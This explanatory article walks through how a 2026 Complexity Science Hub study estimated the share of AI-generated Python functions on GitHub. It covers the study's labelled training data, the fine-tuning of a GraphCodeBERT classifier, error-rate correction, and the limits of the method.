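# How the Complexity Science Hub study detected AI-generated Python code on GitHub

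## What the study measured

*Who is using AI to code?* measures how much of the code on GitHub comes from generative AI, software that produces text or program code on request. GitHub is the largest online platform where programmers store and collaborate on projects. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), a team of four at the Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna, published the study online in *Science* on 22 January 2026. Their main estimate is that AI wrote 29% of the Python functions by US developers at the end of 2024. Python is one of the most widely used programming languages, and a function is a named block of code that performs one task, such as converting a date from one format to another.

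The functions weren't labeled as human-written or AI-generated, so the researchers trained a classifier to score how likely a function was to be AI-generated. They ran it over millions of functions and corrected the resulting count for the classifier's errors. They posted a preprint of the paper in June 2025 and revised it that November. Some numbers in the preprint differ from those in the version published in *Science*.

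### Why the authors inferred AI use from code

The simplest way to learn who uses AI is to ask. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) cites a 2023 GitHub survey in which 92% of developers said they used AI coding tools. That figure is a share of developers, so it counts someone who asks a chatbot one question a month the same as someone who has AI write nearly all their code. It doesn't show how much code either of them produced with AI.

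People may also underreport their AI use. Ling, Kale and Imas (2025) note in *Underreporting of AI Use* that survey estimates of AI use differ by up to 40 percentage points within the same setting. They asked 338 university students about their own use and their peers' use. In *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, a Chicago Booth Review podcast episode, Alex Imas said that about 60% admitted to using AI, while their estimate for other students was almost 90%. Students may overestimate their classmates' use, so concealment may not explain the whole gap, but the gap is wide enough to make self-reports a poor way to track changes of a few percentage points a year.

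Companies can measure their own use of AI-generated code better than surveys can, because they can log what a tool inserts. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) mentions one such case in its review of earlier work, in which Meta's in-house assistant CodeCompose generated 8% of the company's code. This figure covers one tool at one firm, so it can't be used to compare countries such as France and India.

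Experiments can instead measure how AI affects speed on a set task. In one that Robbes and colleagues also describe, 95 programmers built a small web server, and Copilot, GitHub's assistant that suggests code as the programmer types, let them finish 55% faster. Daniotti and colleagues object that such studies typically count people as "treated" once they have access to AI, without recording how much they use it, and follow them only for a short time.

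The remaining evidence of AI use is the code itself. When developers save work to a GitHub project, they create a commit, which records the changes along with an author's name, a time and a short message. A commit has no required field for the origin of each line, so a function the author typed, one Copilot completed and one the author pasted from ChatGPT can all look alike in the record. Robbes and colleagues point out that tools that complete code inside the editor leave no explicit trace.

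Khosravani and Mockus searched more than 180 million repositories, the stored files and histories of software projects, for traces of AI tools. In the data up to December 2024, they found Copilot's configuration file in 92,276 projects, but traces of Copilot in fewer than 0.5% of commits. Cursor and Windsurf, two code editors with AI built in, had left almost no traces. Newer coding agents, which carry out whole tasks by themselves, often sign their commits, but users can turn the signature off, and its form varies. By combining several search methods on data from October 2025, Khosravani and Mockus found 850,157 commits by Anthropic's agent Claude Code. Searching only for the agent's own account as the author found 28,154 of them, or 3.3%.

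Some developers disclose AI help in a comment next to the code. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) draws on 35,278 such comments from 12,944 Python and JavaScript repositories. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2025) used a similar search for credits to ChatGPT, Copilot and two other tools, and found 82,413 files. Its authors think that openly credited code is probably only a fraction of the AI-assisted code in public repositories, so counts like these can't be used to calculate what share of code is AI-assisted.

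Daniotti and colleagues wanted to cover 2019 to 2024, when signatures would have helped even less than they do now. Khosravani and Mockus found no trace of Claude Code or three other agents of the 2025 generation in their December 2024 data. The main exception in that period was Replit, an online coding service that stamps its commits automatically. A study of the period therefore had to distinguish AI code from human code using the code itself.

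### Whose code the sample contains

The study assigned developers to countries using the location they enter in their GitHub profiles. As a check, the preprint reports that the number of users per country according to the profiles closely matches the number according to IP addresses, which indicate where a computer connects from. This supports the country totals, but the sample excludes people who leave the location field empty, and the check cannot show whether they write code in the same way as people who fill it in.

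For the US, Daniotti and colleagues took every commit by 100,097 users to open-source Python projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse. For China, France, Germany, India and Russia, they randomly sampled 2,000 developers from each country for each of six years, 60,000 in total. The preprint gives computing cost as the reason for sampling. Its abstract reports a total of 170,000 developers, compared with 160,097 in *Science*. The smaller samples make the estimates for the five countries more subject to chance than the US estimate. Programmers in China who use GitHub may also not be typical, as the researchers acknowledge, because many programmers there use a rival platform, Gitee.

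The researchers then copied the projects and extracted their 31 million commits from the beginning of 2019 to the end of 2024. The estimate is based on 5 million functions from these commits, which the classifier scored. Those functions can have come from at most 5 million commits, so at least 26 million commits, about 84% of the total, contributed no function to the estimate.

### What the percentage is a percentage of

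Much of the drop from commits to functions comes from a selection rule. A commit may touch a function without rewriting it, and the researchers wanted functions that were largely new. In the preprint, they kept a function only if the commit had modified more than 80% of its lines. A ten-line function therefore qualifies if the commit changed nine or ten lines, but not if it changed eight, which is exactly 80%. The *Science* paper describes the functions in its main chart as "created or substantially changed", which fits this rule, although the 80% figure comes from the preprint.

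A rule of this kind makes sense because if a commit changes one line in ten, the other nine reflect whoever wrote them earlier, perhaps years before. A classifier that reads the whole function would treat that older style as if it dated from the new commit. But the rule also excludes a lot of ordinary programming, including one-line bug fixes, the small completions that Copilot offers inside existing functions, and everything outside functions, such as import statements, settings and the loose lines of a short script. The effect on the estimate is hard to tell, since the rule discards small edits by people as well as by AI. If developers use AI mostly for whole new functions and make repairs by hand, the share of AI in all changed code was below 29%. If they mostly accept short suggestions inside old functions, it could have been higher.

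The adoption rate is the estimated fraction of Python functions that AI generated, out of all those that the sampled developers of one country created or largely rewrote in public projects during a given period.

The study counts each function once, whatever its length, so the rate is not a share of lines. It also doesn't show what share of developers use AI. The rate would be 29% if 29% of equally productive developers wrote all their functions with AI and the rest wrote none with it, or if every developer used AI for 29% of their functions. Nor does the rate directly measure working time, because programmers also spend hours reading, testing and discussing code, and a function that took AI ten seconds counts as much as one that took a person an afternoon.

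The study's result covers only Python code on GitHub, which is about 17% of the code there by the estimate the study uses. It leaves out companies' private code. Daniotti and colleagues argue that the result may hold more widely, because Microsoft and Amazon have claimed similar rates for their own programming. Those claims are weak support, because they reached the public through press reports and the two companies may not count the same thing as the study does.

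The word "generated" also needs some care, because the classifier has only two categories, human and AI, while real functions are often mixtures. A person may draft a function and have AI tidy it up, or AI may draft it and a person rename the variables. The paper's abstract uses the phrase AI "writes" for 29% of functions. The longer summary that accompanies it in *Science* uses the looser and probably better phrase "produced with substantial AI support".

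### The estimates for six countries

By the end of 2024, AI had generated an estimated 29% of Python functions in the US. The summary in *Science* puts France at 23% and Germany at 24%. The Complexity Science Hub's press release, *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code*, reverses the two figures, but the samples are too small for a one-point difference to mean much. India had reached 20% after a slow start. The press release gives 15% for Russia and 12% for China. It also puts the US rate at around 5% in 2022, and in places dates the latest figures to early 2025. The study reports jumps in the US curve after the preview release of Copilot, the launch of ChatGPT, and the arrival of GPT-4 and its contemporaries. The replication files, *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026), contain a corrected share and a standard error, a measure of sampling uncertainty, for each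 country and year.

### From a score to a share

All these percentages depend on how often the classifier is wrong. An example with invented numbers will introduce the measures of error. Suppose someone tests a classifier on 200 functions of known origin, half human-written and half AI-generated.

| Origin of the function | Flagged as AI-generated | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | 90 | 10 | 100 |
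| Human-written | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| All | 95 | 105 | 200 |

The true positive rate is the share of AI-generated functions that the classifier flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of human-written functions that it flags by mistake, here 5%. Precision is the share of flagged functions that are AI-generated, here 90 out of 95, or about 95%.

Precision depends heavily on the share of AI-generated functions in the test set. If the same classifier is run on 1,000 functions, of which only 100 came from AI, it flags 90 of those 100 and, at a false positive rate of 5%, 45 of the 900 human-written ones. Only 90 of the 135 flags are then correct, a precision of 67%. Precision measured on a balanced test therefore does not carry over to GitHub, where the share of AI-generated functions is unknown and changes from year to year.

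The classifier gives each function a score and flags those that score above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more AI code but also wrongly flags more human code. To judge a classifier without settling on a threshold, researchers plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold, which produces the ROC curve. Scott Logic (2024), a software consultancy that tested detectors of AI code, describes the ideal curve as climbing straight up the left edge of the chart and then running along the top, so that the area under it is 1.

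This area, the ROC AUC, is the fraction of pairs in which the AI-generated function scores higher than the human-written one. Pairing each of the 100 AI-generated functions with each of the 100 human-written ones makes 10,000 pairs. If the AI-generated function scores higher in 9,000 of them, the ROC AUC is 0.9. Guessing gives 0.5. The ROC AUC measures how well the scores separate the two groups, but estimating AI's share requires the number of false alarms at the threshold actually used, which the ROC AUC does not give.

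In the example with 1,000 functions, the classifier flagged 13.5% as AI-generated when only 10% were. It would still flag about 5% of code from a year before AI tools existed. Daniotti and colleagues therefore could not simply report the share of flagged functions. They first built a labelled set of functions of known origin by collecting human-written code and having two language models in turn describe and rewrite it. They trained the classifier on part of this set and tested it on the rest. They then applied the classifier to the 5 million functions from GitHub to get a detection rate, the share of functions flagged before any correction. A short formula gives the adoption rate from the detection rate and the two error rates measured on labelled functions.

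## The labelled examples

Daniotti et al. took the human-written examples in their labelled set from 2018 GitHub code and two published collections of programming problems. For the AI examples, they had large language models, the type of AI behind ChatGPT, write new versions of the same functions.

### Human code from 2018

Most of the human examples are a random sample of Python functions that GitHub users created in 2018. The researchers chose that year because it came before the release of any AI model that could write code well. GitHub previewed Copilot in June 2021, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Code editors in 2018 could complete a variable name or suggest the next few words, but no tool in common use could write a whole working function on request.

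Some of this code was not typed by a person, because programmers have long used ordinary software to produce repetitive code from templates. According to *Analysis of ChatGPT on Source Code* (2023), OpenAI trained Codex, an early model for programming, on code from 54 million GitHub repositories. The paper reports that OpenAI removed files that looked auto-generated, judging by signs such as very long lines and few letters, and that this cut the Python data from 179 to 159 gigabytes, or by about 11%. Daniotti and colleagues don't mention such a filter in the preprint, so their human examples probably include some template code. This does little harm, because the classifier has to separate the output of language models from all other code, including template code.

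A function from 2023 may have been written by ChatGPT, and labelling it human would have trained the classifier to overlook similar code. Functions from 2019 and 2020 would have been nearly as safe as those from 2018, but leaving them out of the labelled set makes them useful as a check. The researchers also estimated AI use in those years, and the corrected estimate should be close to zero. In the preprint, the US estimate for 2020 is 0%.

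### The shortage of recent human code

Programming habits change, so a classifier whose human examples all date from 2018 may mistake newer human habits for signs of AI. For example, since October 2020, Python programmers have been able to write `list[int]` to indicate that a function expects a list of whole numbers. In 2018 they normally had to import `List` and write `List[int]`. If the newer form appears in some of the AI examples and none of the human ones, the classifier may learn to treat it as a sign of AI. It would then give a higher score to a function that a person wrote in 2023 using the newer form. As more people adopted that form, these false alarms would increase, and the study would overestimate both the level of AI use and its growth.

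An old sample can also make the test too easy. Some of the 2018 functions were probably written in Python 2, which lost official support in January 2020 and which current models rarely use unless asked. A classifier can correctly label such functions as human by their outdated syntax, but this doesn't help it recognize human code from 2024.

Daniotti et al. recognized that coding styles change, and they added human-written functions from what they call the HumanEval datasets "for the years 2022 and 2024". The preprint names two collections, HumanEval and HumanEval-X. OpenAI published HumanEval in July 2021 to measure how well language models write code. It contains 164 Python problems, each with a short description of a function, a human-written solution and tests to check solutions. HumanEval-X extends the same problems to other programming languages. *An Empirical Study on Automatically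 Detecting AI-Generated Source Code* (2024) gives its size as 820 samples in Python, C++, Java, JavaScript and Go, or 164 per language. The Python samples repeat HumanEval and the other 656 are in other languages, so HumanEval-X adds no new Python examples.

The two collections therefore contribute at most 164 different problems with human solutions in Python. The preprint reports about 4,000 human examples in total, so at most about 4% are newer than 2018, or 8% if the researchers counted the same problems twice. The remaining 3,700 to 3,800 functions are from 2018.

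The years that Daniotti et al. give for the collections don't match the papers they cite, which date from 2021 for HumanEval and 2023 for HumanEval-X. They may mean later releases of the files, but a later release doesn't change when the code was written. According to the preprint, they included the two collections to add human code from years when AI tools had become more widely available. HumanEval appeared a month after the Copilot preview, so its solutions barely fit that description. If these solutions are the only human examples from after 2018, the labelled set contains no human Python from 2022, 2023 or 2024, when most of the growth in AI use took place.

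The solutions are also unusual examples of human code. The first HumanEval problem is to check whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given distance. A function in a GitHub project is more likely to read a settings file or query a database, and it often calls other functions from the same project. These short, self-contained solutions are weak evidence of how people wrote project code in 2021, let alone in 2024. Because the solutions have been online since 2021, later models may have been trained on them and may reproduce them almost exactly. The labelled set would then contain nearly identical functions with opposite labels.

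### From a human function to an AI version

The researchers made the AI examples in two steps. One language model described a human-written function in English, and a second model wrote a function from the description. The preprint lists three OpenAI models: GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini.

It also gives the prompts, the written instructions to the models. A general instruction tells the model that it is an expert Python programmer. The first step's prompt introduces the code as a Python script and asks for a description of the task or tasks it solves, "explaining the input and the output specifications for each function". The second step's prompt supplies this description and asks for the full code that matches it, in a single block, with no clarifications before or after. Without that last instruction, the model might have added explanations, and the classifier could have learned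 to recognize those instead of the code.

The following function is an invented example of code a programmer might have written in 2018. It averages the temperatures in a table, skipping rows where the temperature is missing.

```python
def avg_temp(rows):
    tot = 0
    n = 0
    for r in rows:
        if r[1] != '':
            tot += float(r[1])
            n += 1
    if n == 0:
        return None
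    return tot / n
```

In the first step, a model might produce this description of the function: "The function calculates the average temperature from a list of rows. The second item in each row is either a temperature stored as text or an empty string. The function returns the average as a decimal number, or None if there are no temperatures."

The second model receives only this description and might write:

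```python
def calculate_average_temperature(rows):
    """
    Calculate the average temperature from a list of rows.

    Rows with an empty temperature are skipped.
    Returns None if there are no temperatures.
    """
    temperatures = [float(row[1]) for row in rows if row[1] != ""]

    if not temperatures:
        return None

    return sum(temperatures) / len(temperatures)
```

Both functions do the same job. The second has longer names, a description at the top (a docstring) and a one-line list instead of the loop. The researchers would label the first function human and the second AI-generated, and the classifier would have to find the differences that recur across thousands of such pairs. If each human function has one AI counterpart, the set contains about 8,000 functions.

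The preprint doesn't specify which of the three models described functions and which wrote them. The classifier's only input is the code, so it learns the style of the models that wrote it. If GPT-4o-mini wrote all the AI examples, for instance, they would show only that model's style. None of the three is Codex, the model behind Copilot when it launched in 2021. The early part of the US curve therefore depends on Codex having written code much like that of its successors. Daniotti et al. ran separate tests for later models.

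The prompts also refer to scripts, while the study classifies functions. A model writing a full script may add import lines before the function and a small demonstration after it. The preprint doesn't explain whether the researchers removed these additions. If they didn't, the classifier could have identified some AI examples by this extra code. The replication files, *Data from*, include the code of labelled functions, their true labels and the classifier's predictions, so other researchers can check for it.

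### Why the second model doesn't see the original

Daniotti et al. contrast their procedure with earlier work, citing *Uncovering LLM-Generated Code* (Ye, Du and colleagues, 2025), which asks a single model to explain what a piece of code does and then rewrite it in the same answer. The model still has access to the original while it writes, so it can keep the names, the order of the steps and any oddities.

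AI rewrites that stay too close to the human code would be a problem in a training set. Suppose a model rewrote the human-written function `avg_temp` by adding a docstring and keeping everything else. The same loop and short names would appear under both the "human" and "AI" labels, so the classifier could learn only from the docstring. Daniotti and colleagues call this an unnecessarily strong correlation between the human code and its transcription.

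Ye and colleagues, however, use the resemblance between original and rewritten code to detect AI-generated code. They had observed that a language model changes AI-generated code less than human code when rewriting it. Their detector removes comments and empty lines from a piece of code, has a model rewrite it several times, and measures the average similarity between the new versions and the original. If the average is above a threshold, the detector flags the code as AI-generated. It doesn't need a labelled set for training. With eight rewrites by Meta's CodeLlama, it achieved an average ROC AUC of 0.80 on one collection of programming problems and 0.82 on another. The best of the text detectors that Ye and colleagues adapted to code for comparison averaged 0.67 and 0.63.

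Ye and colleagues created their AI examples by giving four models the problem descriptions that came with the two collections and having them write solutions. Their AI examples therefore also came from English descriptions, so the objection by Daniotti et al. to building a training set by rewriting, though a good one, doesn't apply to theirs. Most functions on GitHub have no description detailed enough to reproduce them, which is why Daniotti and colleagues needed a first model to write some.

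The second model never receives the human code, which protects the AI examples from copying. Using two different models adds less, since a single model could also have written the function in a new conversation that contained only the description. The description can still pass on some features of the original. If it explains the function step by step, the second model may follow the same order, and if it mentions the function's name, the model may reuse that name.

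### What matching by task achieves

The functions people ask AI to write are not a random sample. If the researchers had paired GitHub code with answers that ChatGPT had given to students, the human examples might have been full of database queries and the AI examples full of sorting exercises. A classifier could then have scored well by labelling every function that sorts a list as AI-generated. On GitHub, it would have measured how common sorting functions are, regardless of whether a person or an AI wrote them.

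Each task in the labelled set appears under both the human and AI labels. A sorting function from 2018 has an AI counterpart that also sorts, so the task alone doesn't help the classifier guess the label. *MultiAIGCD* (2025), a dataset for testing detectors of AI code in several programming languages, also pairs human and AI solutions to the same problems, to make their differences easier to compare. Its human code comes from CodeNet, a collection of solutions to programming problems. Daniotti and colleagues mainly used code from real projects, which is closer to what they wanted to measure.

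Matching by task leaves other differences between the two groups, such as the age of the human code and its dependence on the project around it. A human function might call `self.load_user()`, which its author defined elsewhere in the project. The second model isn't given that definition, so it may write a self-contained function that loads the user in some other way. The classifier could learn from this to treat calls to other parts of a project as a sign of human code. It would then tend to miss AI code on GitHub that makes such calls.

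Every AI example is also a counterpart of a function that a person chose to write. The team behind Droid, another collection for training detectors, worried that a detector might become too specialized in AI code that completes human samples. The team therefore added programs that models had written for imaginary users with different profiles, without starting from human code, according to *Can we tell when AI wrote that code?*, an article by MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi. Such programs can include code that AI writes but people rarely do, but they have no human counterparts, so they lack the advantage of matching by task.

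### How developers use AI in practice

The second model in the study received a complete description and answered once, whereas developers who use a chatbot often work over several turns. *Developer-LLM Conversations* (2025) analyses 82,845 real conversations about code, with 311,161 turns in total, or just under four per conversation. Many involve informal questions and debugging. The function a developer saves may be the third or fourth version, after corrections that were not in the initial description. Daniotti et al. also tested their classifier on code from real conversations and found somewhat lower accuracy.

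Autocomplete differs even more from the study's procedure. Copilot bases its suggestions on the code already in the editor. If a programmer has typed `def avg_temp(rows):` and `tot = 0`, a good suggestion continues with `tot` and fits the style of the lines above it. The suggested code can look much more like the programmer's own than a function generated from a description does. The researchers deliberately kept this kind of resemblance out of their AI examples, but it is normal in the code they wanted to classify.

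The same applies when developers paste in an existing function and ask AI for a cleaner version, which is close to the rewriting that Ye and colleagues used for detection. If the new version changes more than 80% of the lines, it enters the study's sample. It may still have the original's names and structure, and the labelled set has no AI examples of this kind. *AIGCodeSet* (2024) covers more ways of using AI, with 2,828 pieces of Python code that three models generated in three usage scenarios. However, its 4,755 human examples are answers to programming problems from CodeNet.

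Developers also revise what AI gives them. Ye and colleagues imitated this by replacing some of the names in AI-generated code with meaningless ones, such as "var" followed by a number. The more names they replaced, the worse the detectors performed, and when 50% were replaced, they did no better than guessing. Few programmers would choose such names, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much ordinary editing would matter, and Daniotti and colleagues' classifier works differently from the detectors tested. But the result suggests that detectors can depend heavily on names, which are among the easiest things to change.

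In all these cases, AI code on GitHub may look more human than the labelled AI examples do. The classifier would then miss a larger share of it than it missed among those examples, and the study would underestimate AI use. The shortage of recent human code would lead the study to overestimate AI use, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

The labelled set also leaves out functions that people and AI wrote together. According to *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2024), changes signed only by human developers commonly mix AI and human code. *HybridCodeAuthorship* (2026) criticizes existing test sets for treating each piece of code as entirely human or entirely AI-generated, and offers Python files in which lines by people and AI alternate, so that a detector can judge each line separately. Without mixed examples in its training data, the classifier of Daniotti and colleagues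 could not learn how much AI code a function needs before it should count as AI-generated.

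## The model that classifies a function

The labelled set, probably about 8,000 functions, is far too small to train a neural network on Python from scratch, so Daniotti and colleagues started with GraphCodeBERT, an existing model for program code. They added a small layer that turns its output into a score and continued training the model on the labelled functions.

### From text to score

As an invented example, the function `avg_temp` averages the temperatures in a table. GraphCodeBERT's tokenizer first splits the function's text into tokens, which are short pieces from a fixed list of about 50,000. It keeps common words whole and splits rarer ones, so `avg_temp` might become `avg`, `_` and `temp`. It also adds a marker at the start of the text and another at the end.

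The researchers limited each input to 512 tokens. They cut off the end of longer functions (truncation) and filled up shorter ones with blank tokens (padding), so that all inputs had the same length. At ten tokens per line, the limit is about 50 lines. `avg_temp` fits easily, but the classifier would score a 100-line function on its first half. If a person wrote that half and AI wrote the rest, the AI part would not affect the score.

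GraphCodeBERT then converts each token into a vector of 768 numbers and passes the vectors through 12 layers. In each layer, it recalculates every vector from a weighted mix of the others, a procedure called attention. The vector for `tot` in the last line of `avg_temp` can therefore include information from the loop line that increases `tot`. Classifiers of this type usually use the start marker's final vector as a summary of the whole function.

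The added layer is linear, which means that it multiplies each of the 768 numbers by a weight and adds up the results, plus a constant. It does this once for "human" and once for "AI", which takes 1,538 weights in all. The softmax function turns the two results, *h* for human and *a* for AI, into probabilities that add up to 1:

```
p(AI) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(h))
```

exp(*a*) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power *a*. If the layer gives 2 for AI and −1 for human, the score is 7.39 / (7.39 + 0.37), or 0.95. The score depends only on the difference between the two outputs, so 5 and 2 would give the same score.

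### Pretraining and the data-flow graph

Most of what the classifier can detect about Python code comes from GraphCodeBERT's pretraining, which did not involve distinguishing AI code from human code. In *GraphCodeBERT*, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2020) describe starting from the weights of an earlier model, CodeBERT, and training on 2.3 million functions in six programming languages, each with its documentation.

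For one of the three training tasks, Guo and colleagues picked 15% of the tokens at random, hid most of them and trained the model to restore them. If the hidden token is the `n` in `return tot / n`, a good guess depends on the earlier lines that count the temperatures.

The other two tasks used a data-flow graph, which records where the value of each variable comes from. Here is a short example:

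```python
price = cost + tax
price = price - discount
total = price
```

The name `price` stands for two different amounts. In the graph, each appearance of a variable is a separate node, and arrows lead to it from the nodes that supply its value. Arrows run from `cost` and `tax` to the `price` in the first line. Arrows also run from that `price` and `discount` to the new `price` in the second line, and from the new `price` to `total`. If a programmer renamed all the variables, the arrows would stay the same.

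Guo and colleagues extracted the graph with a parser, a program that breaks code down according to the grammar of its language. They appended up to 128 variables to the token sequence and restricted attention so that a variable's vector could draw only on itself, the variables that supply its value, and its own place in the code. During training, they hid some of the graph's arrows, or some of the links between variables and code, and the model had to predict them.

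The graph helped a little when Guo and colleagues tested the model on finding the right function for an English description. On a measure that equals 1 if the right function always comes first, GraphCodeBERT scored 0.713 with data flow and 0.693 without it. CodeBERT also scored 0.693. In one of their examples, a function calculates both the sum and the mean of some numbers and returns the sum, as its comment describes. When they changed the code to return the mean, the full model's probability that the comment was correct fell from 0.66 to 0.46. Without data flow, the probability fell only from 0.87 to 0.86.

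### Did the classifier receive the graph?

Daniotti et al. write in both *Science* and the main text of the preprint that GraphCodeBERT represents a function "using its tokens, comments, and the dataflow graph of its variables". But the preprint's methods section describes only the tokenizer, the 512-token limit, truncation and padding. A tokenizer doesn't produce a dataflow graph. The researchers would have needed a parser, a list of variables for each function and special attention rules to supply one, and the methods section mentions none of these. The replication files don't show whether the classifier used the graph, because their file list includes no trained model or training script.

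The classifier probably received only tokens, because the researchers used a training tool from Hugging Face, whose standard software runs GraphCodeBERT on tokens alone. In that case, the phrase in the main text would describe how Guo and colleagues designed the model, not what the study fed into it. The classifier would still have started from weights trained with graphs.

The exact form of the classifier's input matters little for the 29% estimate, as long as the researchers prepared the GitHub functions in the same way as the labelled ones, because the error rates they measured would then apply to both. It matters more to someone who wants to rebuild the classifier.

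### How the researchers trained it

The weights of the added layer start out random, so its first scores are little better than guesses. Training changes the weights step by step to reduce the loss, a measure of how wrong the scores are. Daniotti and colleagues used cross-entropy, which for a single function is:

```
loss = -log p(true label)
```

The training software uses the natural logarithm and averages the loss over many functions. If an AI-generated function scores 0.95, its loss is 0.05. If a human-written function gets the same score, the probability for its true label is only 0.05, so its loss is 3.0. Confident mistakes therefore have by far the largest influence on training.

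The researchers could have frozen GraphCodeBERT and trained only the added layer. Instead they fine-tuned all the weights, about 125 million, so that the vectors themselves could adapt to the differences between human and AI code. With so many weights and so few examples, a model can memorize its training functions instead of finding patterns that carry over to new ones. The preprint gives these settings:

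| Setting | Value | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Split | 80% training, 20% evaluation | Keeps some functions out of training, to check the model on them |
| Epochs | 10 | Sets how many times training goes through all the functions |
| Batch size | 32 per device | Bases each update of the weights on 32 functions at a time |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 | Keeps updates small, so that they don't erase the pretraining |
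| Weight decay | 0.005 | Pulls weights slightly toward zero, to discourage memorizing |
| Warm-up | 1,000 updates | Raises the learning rate gradually from zero, to steady the early phase |
| Checkpoint | Best on the evaluation set | Keeps the best of the versions saved after each epoch |

If the labelled set has 8,000 functions, training uses 6,400 of them, which makes 200 batches per epoch and 2,000 updates in total. The warm-up then lasts for half of the training. On two graphics processors, each update would cover 64 functions, halving the number of updates, and the learning rate would reach its full value only at the end. At such a low learning rate, weight decay has almost no effect, shrinking a weight by at most 0.01% over 2,000 updates. The main protections against memorizing the training data are therefore the small updates and the choice of the best checkpoint, although choosing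 it on the evaluation set can make the results on that set look slightly too good.

### GPTSniffer, the model for the design

The design follows GPTSniffer, a detector that Nguyen, Di Rocco and colleagues presented in *Is this Snippet Written by ChatGPT?* (2023). They fine-tuned CodeBERT to distinguish human code from ChatGPT's. In their preprint, Daniotti and colleagues call GPTSniffer a detector for JavaScript, but its data were in Java, a different language.

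Nguyen and colleagues used 601 human solutions to exercises from a Java textbook, all from one GitHub repository, and 609 ChatGPT solutions to the same exercises. They added 137 popular human-written snippets from GitHub and 137 ChatGPT answers to unrelated requests, such as one for a binary search program. They used 80% of the data for training, 10% for validation and 10% for a final test, whereas Daniotti and colleagues had no separate test set.

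When they trained and tested GPTSniffer on the textbook exercises, its accuracy was 99% or 100%. On a mixture of all the snippets, its accuracy was between 90% and 96%, depending on how they prepared the code. But when they trained it on the exercises and tested it on the unrelated snippets, accuracy fell to 62%. It classified all the ChatGPT code correctly, but it also classified 75% of the human code as ChatGPT's.

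The likely reason is that all the human code in training came from a single repository, so the classifier labeled anything that didn't resemble it as AI. Daniotti and colleagues drew their human functions at random from GitHub, which makes such a collapse much less likely. Still, the result is a good reason not to rely on a near-perfect score from matched pairs.

GPTSniffer was far more accurate than the prose detectors people were using on code at the time. It labelled 99 of 100 short snippets correctly, compared with 64 for GPTZero, a commercial detector. On 100 longer snippets, it again got 99 right, compared with 61 for OpenAI's text classifier. But the comparison favoured GPTSniffer, because all the snippets came from the textbook exercises, the kind of code it had trained on.

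### What gives AI code away

The docstring and longer names in the AI version of `avg_temp` are two possible cues. *AICD Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detectors, gives a longer list of suspected signs of AI, including tutorial-like comments, phrases such as "This function...", placeholder names, unused imports and redundant checks. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, summarized these features for use in prompts, so the list is more useful as a source of hypotheses than as evidence.

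Nguyen and colleagues tested whether GPTSniffer relied on some cues by removing them. On the mixed snippets, its accuracy was 94% with the code unchanged and 96% without comments, package names and imports from the same project. When they also renamed the human-written classes and removed all other imports, it was 92%, and without tabs and line breaks it was 90%. The test set had only 295 snippets, so one percentage point is about three snippets, and the small differences may be chance. But the classifier still did well without comments or layout.

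Variable names stayed in the code throughout these tests, so the results don't contradict the renaming experiment by Ye and colleagues, in which names mattered a lot.

Regularity is a less visible cue. Language models favour likely continuations, so their code may be more predictable than people's. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) measures this by training a simple statistical model on 90% of the code by one author, human or AI, and calculating how well it predicts each token in the other 10%, mostly from the five tokens before it. Better predictions indicate more regular code. The tokenizer discards spaces and line breaks, so the measure captures regularity in wording and structure but not in layout. GraphCodeBERT learned to predict hidden tokens, so its vectors may well contain similar information. The supplementary references in *Science* include work on the readability,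 indentation and "naturalness" of code, which suggests that Daniotti et al. had cues like these in mind.

The useful cues also depend on how much code a detector judges at once. Rahman (2024) and three co-authors compared 14,485 Python functions and 11,913 classes, which bundle functions and data, with versions written by four AI models. They trained classifiers on interpretable software metrics. Whether a classifier judged functions or classes mattered more than which model had written the code. GPTSniffer's results on Java programs are therefore only a rough guide to what works on single Python functions.

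### Why the score comes without a reason

With a classifier like Rahman's, a researcher can look up which metrics raised the score. That isn't possible with GraphCodeBERT, because its score results from millions of weights acting together, and training doesn't assign any of the 768 numbers in the summary vector to a feature a person would recognize, such as docstrings or long names.

A separate analysis, such as gradient attribution, can hint at what influenced a verdict. Gradient attribution calculates how strongly the score responds to small changes in each token's vector. *Droid* (2025) applied it to its own detector's mistakes. In a human-written snippet that the detector had flagged as AI-generated, the method highlighted repeated spaces in a comment and wording that chatbots often use when they explain code. In an AI-generated snippet that had passed as human, it highlighted a licence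 notice. Such an analysis shows which tokens influenced one verdict, but not whether the same tokens would matter in another function.

The score is also not the probability that AI wrote a particular function. The classifier was trained on functions of which about half were AI-generated, and softmax scores are often overconfident even on data like the training set. A function from 2019, before any AI tool could have written it, would be human-written even if it scored 0.95.

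## The authors' tests and the error rates

Daniotti et al. measured the classifier's errors on labelled functions they had kept out of training. They also tested the classifier on code by newer AI models and on code from real conversations with ChatGPT. Code from the years before AI coding tools provides a separate check.

### The reported scores

The preprint gives a ROC AUC of 0.9643 and an average precision of 0.9685. In *Science*, Daniotti et al. give a ROC AUC of 0.96 and an "Average Rate of True positives" of 0.95.

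A ROC AUC of 0.96 means that the classifier gives a random AI-generated function from the test set a higher score than a random human-written one 96% of the time. The preprint reports the figure to four decimal places, which is more precise than the test can support. If the researchers tested on 20% of 8,000 functions, they had about 800 of each kind, and a different random selection could have changed the result by almost 0.01 in either direction.

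Average precision is calculated from a list of the test functions sorted by score, from highest to lowest. It is the mean of the precision values at each AI-generated function, where precision is the share of AI-generated functions among all those from the top of the list to that point. If five functions come in the order AI, AI, human, AI, human, the values are 1, 1 and 0.75, and their mean is 0.92. Random guessing gives an average precision roughly equal to the share of AI-generated functions in the test, or about 0.5 if half are AI-generated. Like ordinary precision, average precision would therefore be lower on GitHub code from 2021, when AI-generated functions were rare.

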